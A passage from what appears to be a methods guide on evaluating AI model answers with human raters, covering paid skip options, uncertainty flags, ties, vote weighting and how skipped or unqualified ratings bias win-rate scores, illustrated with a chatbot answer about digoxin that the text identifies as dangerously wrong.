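The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *T*, below which raters should skip, and mixes gold questions into the work. Each rater starts with a small bonus. For every gold question, the bonus is multiplied by 1/*T* if the rater answers correctly, stays the same if the rater skips, and drops to zero if the rater answers wrongly. If *G* is the number of gold questions and *M* is the largest possible bonus, the starting amount is *M* × *T*^*G*, so a rater who gets every gold question right earns *M*. The evaluator can also pay a fixed wage.

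When *T* = 0.5, a correct answer doubles the bonus and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a rater who is 40 percent sure of an answer gives it, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Skipping leaves the bonus unchanged, so the rater should skip. A rater who is 80 percent sure can expect a multiplier of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and should answer. The expected bonus is the same either way when the rater's confidence equals *T*. Because raters don't know which questions are gold, they have to apply the same reasoning to all of them.

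A rater can be only 40 percent sure of their best answer when there are at least three options, such as four possible doses. In a side-by-side comparison without ties, confidence in the preferred answer is never below 50 percent, because someone who is 40 percent sure of A is 60 percent sure of B. *T* therefore has to be above 0.5. With *T* = 0.75, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3. A rater who is 60 percent sure expects a multiplier of 0.8 and should skip, while one who is 90 percent sure expects 1.2 and should answer.

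Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that rewards honest skipping and also pays no bonus to someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. They also prove that a rule can reward honest skipping only if it pays more to a rater who skips everything than to one who gets everything wrong. If skipping every question earns the minimum, guessing can't earn less and might earn more. A vendor that pays nothing for skipped prompts and doesn't penalise wrong answers therefore gives its raters a financial incentive to guess.

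Wiping out the bonus after one wrong answer is harsh. The evaluator can instead divide *M* equally among the gold questions and pay a full share for each correct answer, a fraction *T* of a share for each skip and nothing for each wrong answer. Skipping is still the better choice when the rater's confidence is below *T*. The table compares the two rules for a $10 bonus, five gold questions with two options each, and *T* = 0.75.

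| What the rater does on the gold questions | Bonus under the multiplying rule | Bonus under the adding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all five correctly | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Answers four correctly and skips one | $7.50 | $9.50 |
| Answers four correctly and one wrongly | $0 | $8.00 |
| Skips all five | $2.37 | $7.50 |
| Guesses at random on all five | $0.31 on average | $5.00 on average |

The multiplying rule is much better at keeping money from people who guess or skip everything, which matters on an open platform with anonymous workers. The adding rule seems fairer for specialists whose knowledge the evaluator has already checked, because a good cardiologist will sometimes make a mistake, and few would accept work in which one mistake cancels the whole bonus. Under the adding rule, however, someone who skips nearly everything still earns $7.50, so the evaluator would need another way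 to notice them.

Shah and Zhou tested their multiplying rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip, 35 could skip under the new rule, and 35 could skip and also report how confident they were. This produced 945 pieces of work in total. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the cost was usually the same or lower.

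If people skip the hard questions, the error rate among the questions they answer should fall. The researchers therefore also combined answers by majority vote in the five tasks with multiple-choice questions, using between three and eleven workers per question. The skip option still reduced errors in most cases, often by half or more.

Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary, because workers who have only a few minutes with an unfamiliar pay rule can't be expected to work out the best strategy. The experiments also changed the screen and the pay rule together, so they don't show how much each contributed. People usually notice when they can't make out a word in a recording, but a layperson may not realize that a fluent medical answer is hard to judge.

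Their simulations are optimistic in the same way. One set included workers who misjudge their chances of being right, but they were as likely to underestimate those chances as to overestimate them. People in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment were overconfident on average. Raters like them would answer many questions they should skip, and would lose money as a result. They might learn from those losses if the evaluator showed them their results on the gold questions.

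Fear of losing the bonus pushes the other way. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, modelled workers who mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. In their model, a worker with confidence *t* answers only if

*t*/(1 − *t*) ≥ (*βT*/(1 − *T*))^(*δ*/*α*).

Here *β* describes how heavily losses weigh against gains, *δ* how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and *α* how people distort probabilities. If all three equal 1, the worker answers whenever *t* is at least *T*. With the average values from earlier psychological research (*β* = 2.25, *δ* = 0.88 and *α* = 0.69), a worker given a threshold of 50 percent skips below about 74 percent, and one given a threshold of 75 percent skips below about 92 percent. An evaluator who wanted such workers to skip below 75 percent would need to set *T* at about 51 percent.

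Those figures alone are not enough to set pay, because they come from a theory of how people treat gambles rather than from observing raters. Shah and Zhou argue that workers who do dozens of small tasks a day will come to care about their average earnings rather than each loss. An evaluator can test this with a short trial in which raters report their confidence and then decide whether to answer.

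For specialist prompts, the bigger obstacle is the gold questions. Only specialists can write them and confirm the answers, and many of the most important prompts have no single correct answer. A project that can't find a cardiologist to rate prompts will also struggle to find one to write gold questions about cardiology. Paying raters for honest skipping is therefore most practical where specialists are scarce but available, because a small set of their answers can be used to check a much larger amount of rating.

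### When paid skips waste money

Paying for skips means paying some workers who give no answer. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, studied when this is worthwhile. They assumed that workers arrive at random, an evaluator takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, and workers are paid the same for skipping as for answering. If all workers answer and are right with average probability *μ*, the number of workers needed for a reliable result is roughly proportional to 1/(2*μ* − 1)². If only workers with an accuracy of at least *T* answer, and they make up a share *η* of the workforce, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/((2*T* − 1)²*η*).

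Suppose raters are right 60 percent of the time on average, and the evaluator wants answers only from those who are right at least 80 percent of the time. Without skips, the first expression gives 25. With skips, the second gives about 14 if 20 percent of raters are that good, so the opt-out saves money. If only 5 percent are, it gives about 56, and the opt-out more than doubles the cost. The opt-out breaks even at about 11 percent. The expressions leave out smaller terms and constants, so these numbers show the direction of the effect better than its size.

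Ding and Zhou's formula assumes that workers are filtered by their true accuracy, but a real opt-out can only filter them by their confidence. The savings shrink to the extent that workers' confidence differs from their accuracy.

Opt-outs work better when the evaluator sends prompts first to raters with the relevant expertise. If a cardiology prompt goes to randomly chosen raters and one in 20 can judge it, the evaluator pays about 19 people to decline for each useful answer. If it goes first to people who have passed a cardiology exam, most of them can answer, so the evaluator pays for few skips.

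### Protocols that others have published

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) tested whether language models follow every condition in a complicated request, and had five paid students check 1,000 answers. The researchers acknowledged that no one annotator was likely to know all the subjects, so they let the students research online and took a majority vote.

This was a sensible choice for their material. One of their prompts asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and weren't born in England or Portugal. A student can look up where an explorer was born, and a vote will catch most mistakes. The method would work much less well for judging a treatment plan, because GPQA showed that on hard specialist questions, web search is a poor substitute for training.

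Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, gave an opt-out to language models that act as judges. A cheap model compares two answers first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the comparison gets no rating. On a set of summaries, the researchers wanted the judges to agree with the majority of human raters at least 90 percent of the time. The judges met that target in 91 percent of test runs but rated only 56 percent of the comparisons.

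The models in that experiment are now old, but the way the researchers set the confidence threshold would work for people too. They used 500 comparisons with known human preferences to find the confidence level at which the models agreed with those preferences often enough. When they instead treated GPT-4's confidence as accurate, it rated 90 percent of the comparisons but met the target agreement rate in only 42 percent of runs. An evaluator can likewise have raters report their confidence on a trial set that specialists have also rated, then set the skip threshold at the confidence level where the two groups agree often enough.

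| Protocol | Who judges | What they do when they lack the knowledge | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic, from December 2024 | Contract raters | Rate the parts they understand and add a note | Google hasn't explained how it uses the notes |
| Hao and colleagues | Five students | Research the subject online | Majority vote |
| Shah and Zhou | Mechanical Turk workers | Choose "I'm not sure" and keep their bonus | Majority vote among those who answered |
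| Jung and colleagues | Language models | Abstain below a tested level of confidence | A stronger model judges, or the item stays unrated |

Only the last of these passes the item to a better judge. Shah and Zhou leave it to other researchers to match workers with tasks, and a majority vote among those who answered gives no result if everyone skipped.

### Wording for a rule

In an evaluation of correctness, the best compromise is usually to let raters skip only the truthfulness scale. A generalist who skips it still rates style and format, and a specialist rates truthfulness. The following wording assumes that the form has separate scales and that a panel of specialists can rate what generalists skip.

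> Read the user's prompt before you open the answer. If the answer contained a serious mistake about the subject, could you find it with ten minutes of searching? If you could, rate every scale. If you could not, please don't guess. Choose "I can't judge this" on the truthfulness scale and select a reason, and someone trained in the subject will judge truthfulness. Rate style, format and any instructions you can check as usual. If you choose this option for a prompt in a field you have been tested in, add a sentence about what you would need to know. A prompt being long or dull is not a reason to use this option. We pay you for your time on the prompt either way, and using the option does not lower your quality score.

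The evaluator should delete from the rule any promise it can't keep. If there is no specialist panel, the evaluator can instead tell raters that the project will record the answer's truthfulness as unchecked. For a study of preferences, the rule can be "Choose the answer you would rather have received. You don't need to know the subject." In either kind of study, raters need a separate way to decline harmful content, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake distress for lack of knowledge.

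Raters who decide whether to skip a prompt before they see the answer may skip some difficult prompts whose answers are easy to check. They can still go back and rate those answers. Deciding first also makes the choice depend less on the model. If raters decided after seeing the answer, they might skip more often when it was long and technical, and the wordier model would lose ratings on its hardest prompts.

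### Signs that the rule is failing

The evaluator can test how raters use the option with the labels that prompts already have, without writing any gold answers. Suppose each rater receives 40 everyday prompts and 40 specialist prompts from fields in which they have no training. One rater declines 2 everyday prompts and 30 specialist ones, which is roughly what the evaluator wants. Another declines 18 everyday prompts and 20 specialist ones, probably for reasons other than lack of knowledge. A third declines no everyday prompts and only one specialist prompt, and may be overconfident or may not believe the promise about quality scores.

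The project's records can reveal other problems.

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody declines specialist prompts | Raters can't see the option, lose money by using it or fear it | Check the screen and the pay, then ask raters anonymously |
| Raters decline more often as prompts get longer or the shift goes on | Tiredness or tight deadlines | Allow more time for long prompts |
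| Specialists often decline prompts in their own field | Labels that are too broad, or avoidance | Have a second specialist review a random batch |
| Raters decline one model's answers more often than another's | Raters are deciding after they read the answer | Hide the answer until they have decided |
| Declined prompts wait for weeks | Too few specialists | Recruit more, or narrow the claim |

As with coverage, a single skip rate for the whole project would hide most of these problems, so the evaluator should break it down by field, rater and model.

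## Collecting and using flags about a rater's limits

The rule above is a compromise between skipping a prompt and rating all of it. It works only if the flag is precise enough for an analyst to act on and the analyst does so.

### Four forms of flag

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has failing kidneys and takes digoxin for his heart, and that his doctor has just added a second heart drug, amiodarone. She asks for three short points on whether the drugs are safe together. The chatbot replies that (1) amiodarone can raise his blood level of digoxin, (2) he can keep taking his usual digoxin dose as long as he feels well, and (3) nausea or yellow-tinted vision can be signs of too much digoxin. The second point is dangerous because doctors normally reduce the digoxin dose when they add amiodarone, and failing kidneys clear digoxin more slowly.

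The rater, a former journalist with no medical training, finds the first and third points in a package leaflet but can't tell whether the second is right for this patient. He could record this in four ways.

| Form of flag | What the rater enters | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text note | Truthfulness 4 out of 5. "Clear and short, but I don't know this field." | Read the note and decide what it applies to |
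| "Cannot assess" on each dimension | Style 5, instructions 5, truthfulness "cannot assess: I lack the knowledge" | Leave out truthfulness automatically |
| Confidence score | Truthfulness 4, with 60 percent confidence | Set a cut-off or a weight, after checking what 60 percent means for this rater |
| List of unchecked claims | Points 1 and 3 supported, point 2 unchecked | Send point 2 to a cardiologist |

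A note can contain things that the form's designer didn't foresee, such as "the answer never asks how bad his kidneys are." But software can't average notes, so someone has to read and code each one. That step is easy to leave out in a project with thousands of ratings, and if it is left out, the score of 4 stays unchanged.

A "cannot assess" option is easier to process. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes a test of AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Raters judged consultations by AMIE and by doctors on many items, and could mark an item "Cannot rate / Does not apply" without affecting the others.

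That label covers two situations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic, using a form with an option that also covered a third, "Doctor did not perform this." If that option appeared beside the item "warns about kidney function" in the digoxin example, a rater might choose it because he doesn't know whether the warning is right, because the question doesn't call for one, or because the answer left it out. Only the omission is a fault in the answer, and it should lower the score.

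*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) describes a similar problem. Annotators were supposed to mark a sentence "unable to decide" if it made no claim, but the researchers recognised that people might choose the label for other reasons and left sentences marked this way out of the score. A short list of reasons beside the option would have shown why annotators chose it. "I lack the knowledge," "this doesn't apply," "the answer leaves this out" and "I ran out of time" cover most cases.

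Evaluators should also record a rater's doubt separately from ordinary answers. For an audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled claims as relevant or irrelevant to a prompt, and the rule was to choose "Irrelevant" when unsure. Those labels don't distinguish the claims they thought irrelevant from the ones they were unsure about. They did have a separate label for doubt, "Cannot tell from evidence," when judging whether the evidence supported a claim.

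Confidence scores suit raters who have an opinion but don't fully trust it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a task in which raters checked answers sentence by sentence and could state their confidence. They could also skip a sentence or mark it "Can't Confidently Assess," but the researchers asked them to try to avoid both. As with a skip threshold, an evaluator should check confidence scores against specialists' ratings before using them. The question should have an answer that the evaluator can check, such as "How likely is it that a cardiologist would give the same rating?", because "How sure are you?" is vague on a five-point scale.

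Listing the unchecked claims takes the most work and gives a specialist the most information. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of detecting unsupported claims in AI-written text, annotators filled in a spreadsheet with one row per claim and columns for a label, uncertainty, quoted evidence and comments. Annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also marked which words were wrong in each refuted claim and recorded the web page and passage they had relied on. Their work cost about $7.50 per claim, which would come to about $22.50 for the three points about digoxin. A list of claims also leaves out anything the answer omitted, such as advice to have the father's digoxin level tested.

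For most projects, the best default is to offer a "cannot assess" option on every dimension and ask raters who choose it for a reason. The claim list is worth adding when a specialist will read the answer next. An optional note takes little effort, but it isn't enough on its own.

### Ties and middle scores

Raters who have no way to record doubt will often give an ordinary answer instead, and the data won't show that they were unsure. A tie or a 3 out of 5 looks like the safest choice, but ties can distort the results because each counts as half a win. In the evaluation of A and B, specialists would prefer A on 80 of the 200 specialist prompts. If generalists called all 200 a tie, A would get credit for 100 wins, and its overall win rate would be 58 percent instead of 56.

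A tie is ambiguous even when the rater understands both answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests AI evaluators on pairs of answers with five yes-or-no criteria. If neither answer is ahead on any criterion, the right verdict is "equal." If each is ahead on at least one and no rule prioritizes the criteria, the right verdict is "underdetermined." In one version, the researchers merged the two verdicts into "tie." A generalist who ties two cardiology answers may mean either verdict, or may mean that he couldn't judge the answers.

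For *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith used face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain in 2008 to study what people mean by a middle answer. Each person answered one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, the importance of nanotechnology, or genetically modified (GM) food. Anyone who chose the middle answer, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied," then had to say whether they had no opinion or had one that was "right in the middle." People who said neither description fit explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

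| Question | Said they had no opinion | Said their opinion was in the middle | Hidden "don't know" after coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 65% | 16% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology | 66% | 13% | 84% |
| GM food | 53% | 25% | 69% |

Reclassifying these answers could change a study's conclusions. Men appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women until the researchers reclassified the middle answers that really meant "don't know". The difference then shrank and was no longer significant, partly because fewer people remained in the analysis.

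In a second survey, the researchers printed an explicit "don't know" option on half of the answer cards, but this didn't solve the problem. The share choosing the middle answer about the Commission was 24.7 percent without the option and 23.9 percent with it. More people said "don't know" when the option was printed, but the increase came from those who would otherwise have taken a side.

The researchers attribute this to embarrassment. Among people who gave the middle answer about the Commission when they didn't know, 46 percent were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who openly said "don't know". Raters whom a vendor hired for their knowledge might also be embarrassed to admit they don't know something. However, the researchers chose subjects that few people knew much about, and an interviewer was in the room. Raters fill in a form alone, and a visible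 "don't know" button may work better there, as it did in Elkjær and Wlezien's study.

There appears to be no comparable follow-up of people who rated two AI answers as tied, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Arena in which 30 to 40 percent of comparisons were draws. They had GPT-4.1 label the difficulty of 3,000 prompts. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts, probably because both models got them right. There was no clear excess of draws on hard prompts, although one would expect an excess if voters often used a draw to say "I don't know."

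This is a good reason not to treat every tie as a hidden "don't know." It is weaker evidence about specialist prompts, because a question that is easy for a model can be impossible for a layperson to judge. Hard prompts may also produce fewer true ties, and hidden don't-knows could offset that drop. Arena's voters wrote the prompts themselves and could leave without voting, while a paid rater has to enter a rating.

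Tang and colleagues also found that a draw is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Models with similar ratings drew barely more often than models with very different ratings. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, their predictions of later votes improved by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, depending on the rating system.

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports tie rates of 15.9 percent for experts and 13.9 percent for crowd workers who judged summaries, and takes this as a sign that both groups interpret ties in the same way. But the researchers created the ties by converting scores into comparisons, so no rater chose a tie. Equal scores can hide a preference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same score to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference judgment favoured one. When asked to compare the answers directly,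 it picked a winner 97.9 percent of the time, with 78.5 percent accuracy.

The closest parallel to a hidden "don't know" comes from language models used as judges. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare search passages of known quality. Gemma picked the better passage 50 percent of the time, picked the worse one 6 percent of the time, and called a tie in the remaining 44 percent. The researchers conclude that the models chose a tie when they failed to see the difference. Gemma's stated confidence didn't help identify its mistakes, because it averaged 0.98 when the model was right and 0.96 when it was wrong.

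The closest comparison for human raters is Wu and Aji's accuracy scale. Crowd workers' judgments produced Elo scores of 955 for short answers with several major errors and 963 for short correct answers. With a gap that small, the correct answer is expected to win only 51 percent of the time. The workers may have rated many of the pairs as ties, or they may have guessed, sometimes choosing the correct answer and sometimes the wrong one.

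An evaluator can settle the question for its own raters by copying the British follow-up. After a random sample of ties, it can ask raters whether the two answers were equally good, each was better in some way, or they couldn't tell. If many raters of cardiology prompts say they couldn't tell, ties in that field shouldn't count as half a win.

### Dropping a dimension or calling a specialist

The simplest way to handle a flagged rating is to drop only the affected dimension. The analyst keeps the journalist's 5s for style and instructions and leaves truthfulness blank. When an evaluation compares two systems, a blank for either one should remove the pair of ratings. In the 2024 test of AMIE, researchers excluded a case from the significance test if either AMIE or the doctor had received "Cannot rate / Does not apply." Removing only the flagged rating would have meant comparing AMIE and the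 doctors on different cases. The remaining pairs may still be the easier ones, so evaluators should report how many pairs they dropped in each field.

Dropping the rating leaves it unknown whether the digoxin answer is true. If the claim depends on that, the prompt should go to a specialist. *VeriTrail* provides an example of escalation. The annotators' majority label stood for 81 percent of claims, and one of the researchers decided the rest, where the claim needed documents the annotators didn't have, there was no majority, or the annotators had made a mistake.

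*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* has a useful rule for combining raters. If one annotator marks a claim supported or refuted and another marks it "NotEnoughInfo," the supported or refuted label is kept because it comes with evidence. Two further annotators discuss the claims that remain unresolved. On specialist prompts, the rule needs a safeguard, because a layperson may cite a page that only seems to settle the claim. For example, a page saying that doctors often prescribe digoxin and amiodarone together doesn't support leaving the dose unchanged. In the project's own check, two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94 percent. That check wouldn't necessarily catch this kind of error, because the relabellers worked from the passage that the first annotator had chosen.

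The flag should name the missing knowledge as specifically as the rater can. "Cardiology" is enough for the digoxin question, but some questions need a narrower label. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), general cardiologists assessed test results from 204 patients, and specialists in inherited heart disease then rated their assessments. It also helps to show the specialist which claim the generalist couldn't check, but not the score the generalist was inclined to give, since that could influence the specialist's score.

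### Giving a doubtful vote less weight

An evaluator who can't escalate every flagged comparison can keep the doubtful votes and count them for less. Suppose that one of two answers is better, that each was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, and that raters make errors independently. A vote from someone who is right with probability *q* multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by *q*/(1 − *q*). Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

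log(*q*/(1 − *q*)),

and the answer with the larger total wins.

A cardiologist who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a generalist who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. If five such generalists all disagree with the cardiologist, their combined weight is about 2.0, so the cardiologist narrowly outvotes them, with only a 54 percent chance of being right. A sixth generalist on their side would reverse the result. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40 percent of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts toward the answer they rejected.

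The rule's weak point is its assumption that raters' votes are independent, because generalists can share a preference for the longer or more confident answer. Suppose that ten generalists, each right 60 percent of the time, always vote together because they follow the same cue. Their ten votes contain no more information than one, but the rule gives them a combined weight of about 4.1. This overrules the cardiologist and implies an 86 percent chance that the generalists are right. Counting their votes as one instead gives an 86 percent chance that the cardiologist is right.

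The weights are also reliable only if *q* is measured on the right kind of prompt. Generalists who score 60 percent on ordinary gold questions may do worse than chance on cardiology answers written to sound authoritative. An evaluator who relied on the 60 percent figure would then give their votes a positive weight when it should be negative. Having specialists check flagged votes directly still gives an imprecise estimate. If they review 50 votes and find 60 percent of them right, the margin of error is about 14 points, and the weight could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.0.

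Like the Dawid–Skene method, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability, but it uses the estimates to train models. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it identified a reliable majority and gave less weight to labels from a smaller group. Because it estimates only one reliability per person, however, a rater who judges poems well gets the same weight on prompts about heart drugs. For specialist prompts, an evaluator should drop or escalate flagged truthfulness ratings by default, and weight them only if specialists have measured how often flagged votes in that field are right.

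### Flags that get lost

The most damaging failure is to collect raters' flags and then average the flagged ratings with the rest. The final score then does not reflect the doubts that raters recorded. Raters may believe they have warned the developer, but the developer sees only that every prompt was rated.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an earlier generation of its models, describes a rating scale that hid raters' uncertainty. Annotators chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was. The lowest of the four levels was "negligibly better / unsure," so a rater who saw two equally good answers and one who understood neither chose the same level. The analysis treats that level as pairs of similar answers. Meta's reward models, which learn to predict the raters' choices, matched the choice only about 55 percent of the time at that level, against 81 to 94 percent at the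 highest level when tested on the kind of data each was built for. Meta attributes the lower accuracy to subjectivity and small differences between the answers. Some of it could equally come from raters who were guessing, but nobody can separate the two causes using the labels.

For Llama 3, Meta renamed the lowest level "marginally better," with no mention of being unsure, and trained only on pairs where the rater called one answer "better" or "significantly better" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This filter removes many guesses from the training data, but it could also remove a large share of the specialist prompts, and it keeps the choices of raters who were confident and wrong.

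How a study records "cannot rate" answers can also distort a score. Brodeur and colleagues took the median of three doctors' ratings for each case, but their account of the analysis doesn't mention how they treated the combined "cannot rate" option. If two raters give 5 and 2 and the third can't rate the item, the median is 3.5 if the third rating is left out, 3 if the software stores it as a middle score of 3, and 2 if it stores it as zero.

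An auditor should start with the raw file from the rating platform, because the table that the analysts used may be missing the flags. Suppose the raw file contains 60 truthfulness ratings of A's cardiology answers, and raters flagged 45 of them. The flagged ratings average 4.4 and the others 3.2. If the published score is 4.1, the analysts averaged all 60. If it is 3.2, they left out the flagged ones, and the stated number of ratings should be 15. If the flags are free-text notes, the auditor has to read a random sample and code the notes by hand before making this comparison.

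When the two averages are close, the auditor can test the analysis directly. They change every flagged truthfulness score to 1 in a copy of the data and run the analysis again. If the project drops flagged ratings, the result will be identical.

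## Working out what skipped and unqualified ratings do to the score

An evaluator whose raw file still contains the skips and flags can estimate how much these changed the score. Suppose a new version of B has narrowed A's lead. Competent raters would now prefer A on 440 of the 800 everyday prompts (55 percent) and on 70 of the 200 specialist prompts (35 percent), so A's true win rate is 510 of 1,000 (51 percent). The margin of error on 1,000 prompts is about 3 points, so the result is too close to call.

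### What each rule does to the score

Suppose that raters may skip, and that they return 75 percent of the specialist prompts unrated. They judge the other 50 correctly, and A wins 35 percent of those, or 17.5 prompts with a tie counted as half. The raw win rate is (440 + 17.5) / 850, or 53.8 percent. The error follows a simple rule:

raw score − true score = share of prompts missing × (win rate on rated prompts − win rate on missing prompts).

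Here that is 0.15 × (53.8 − 35), or 2.8 points. Skips have little effect on the score when there are few, or when A does about as well on the skipped prompts as on the rest.

Now suppose that the evaluator forbids skipping and generalists rate all 200 specialist prompts. They pick the better answer 60 percent of the time, whichever model wrote it. A gets credit for 60 percent of the prompts it should win and 40 percent of those it should lose, so its specialist win rate reads 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 47 percent. The overall score is 53.4 percent. In general, when raters are right with probability *q*, a true win rate of *θ* reads as

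½ + (2*q* − 1)(*θ* − ½).

At 60 percent accuracy, only a fifth of the distance from an even split survives, so A's 15-point deficit looks like 3 points.

The generalists may instead follow a cue unrelated to answer quality. If A's answers are longer and generalists choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, A's measured win rate on specialist prompts will be 60 percent, whatever the true rate is.

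| What happens to the 200 specialist prompts | A's specialist win rate | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competent raters judge all of them | 35% | 51.0% |
| Raters skip all of them | No result | 55.0% |
| Raters skip 75% and judge the rest correctly | 35% | 53.8% |
| Generalists judge all of them and are right 60% of the time | 47% | 53.4% |
| Generalists choose A's longer answers 60% of the time | 60% | 56.0% |

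A's weakness on specialist prompts should lower its score by 4 points, from 55 to 51. The measured score misses 2.8 points of that drop when raters skip some of those prompts, and 2.4 points when they guess with 60 percent accuracy. In both cases, the usual margin of error no longer includes 50 percent, so the evaluator would wrongly announce that A is ahead.

Forbidding skips makes the overall score slightly more accurate here. This holds whenever the generalists are right more than about 53 percent of the time and their errors favour neither model. For the results by field, allowing skips works better. With skips, the evaluator has 50 sound specialist ratings that put A at 35 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points, enough to show that A is behind. Without skips, 200 ratings put A at 47 percent, close enough to even that nobody would look further.

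The example with longer answers is plausible. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The better version was nearly always longer, and the lawyers chose it in 70.3 percent of 300 comparisons. When the researchers replaced the weaker version with one longer than the better version, the same lawyers chose the better version only 43.7 percent of the time.

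If A's answers were always the longer ones, those two rates would make a true specialist win rate of 35 percent appear as 61 percent and bring the overall score to 56.2 percent. These figures may exaggerate the lawyers' errors, because the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis. Only 12 lawyers took part in this test, but they were specialists, so an evaluator can't assume that hiring specialists removes the problem.

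### When rated prompts can stand in for skipped ones

Whether an evaluator can correct the score depends on why the ratings are missing. Ratings are *missing completely at random* if every prompt has the same chance of going unrated, as when a server fault deletes a random batch. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the prompt's field. For example, generalists may skip more cardiology than tax law, but within cardiology they are no more likely to skip a prompt that A would have lost than one it would have won. If they are more likely to skip the prompts A would have lost, the ratings are *missing not at random*.

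If ratings are missing at random within each field, the evaluator can reweight the results to give each field the share it had in the original sample. In the example, each rated specialist prompt counts four times, because raters judged one in four. The score becomes 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 35, or 51 percent, which is correct. The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.8 points, because 50 rated specialist prompts represent all 200.

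Now suppose that the 50 rated prompts were the easier ones and that A won half of them. A must then have won 45 of the 150 skipped prompts, or 30 percent. The raw score would be 54.7 percent and the reweighted score 54 percent, so reweighting would remove less than a fifth of the error. The evaluator could also weight by difficulty, using labels assigned before rating began, but this works only if raters judged some of the difficult prompts, because otherwise there are no ratings of them to weight.

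The best evidence that raters skip harder questions comes from medicine. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge five models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and they rated each question's difficulty. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models, answered 75.9 percent of the easiest questions correctly and 47.3 percent of the hardest.

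Part of that link may arise because physicians who can't judge an answer call the question hard for that reason. The physicians also agreed little about which questions were hard. But the models' accuracy generally fell as the difficulty ratings rose, so the ratings must have reflected some real differences in difficulty.

According to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), most survey designers use weights to deal with people who don't respond, even though the assumption behind the weights is implausible for voluntary surveys. An evaluator can't tell from the rated prompts whether the assumption holds. *Efficient moment calculations for variance components* (2016) gives the example of films. People tend to watch and rate films they expect to like, and nobody can tell from those ratings how much lower the missing ones would be.

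The evaluator can find out by sending a random sample of the skipped prompts to specialists, who also need a way to decline prompts. If specialists rate 50 of the 150 and prefer A on 30 percent of them, the corrected score is 0.8 × 55 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.15 × 30, or 51 percent. Rating only a sample adds a standard error of about 1 point.

### Skips that depend on the answers

Skipping can favour a model directly if raters decide whether to skip after reading the answers. Suppose B's winning answers to specialist prompts tend to be technical, and raters skip technical answers more often. They rate 28 of the 70 prompts that A should win but only 22 of the 130 that B should win. Every rating is correct, yet A wins 56 percent of the rated specialist prompts. The raw overall score is 55.1 percent, and reweighting by field moves it to 55.2 percent, slightly further from the true score.

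In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), annotators wrote training examples based on short passages and could skip any prompt they found unusable. They skipped about 2.5 percent of prompts in one version of the task and about 10 percent in another, which required two passages that were both comprehensible and different enough from each other, so skipping depended on the texts. Raters who compare two answers could also skip pairs that are hard to follow or hard to tell apart.

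When raters score one answer at a time, the evaluator can compare how often they skip each model's answers. This check needs a lot of data. If raters skip 30 percent of model A's 200 specialist answers and 40 percent of model B's, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so smaller differences would be hard to distinguish from chance. A difference in skip rates also doesn't show how much the skips changed the score.

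The check doesn't work for side-by-side comparisons of the same two models, because each skip removes an answer from both. Both models end up with the same number of ratings, but the skipped prompts may be the ones that B would have won. Having raters decide whether to skip a prompt before they see the answers prevents most of this bias. If the raters have already finished, the evaluator can again send specialists a random sample of the skipped pairs.

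### Bounds on what the missing ratings could do

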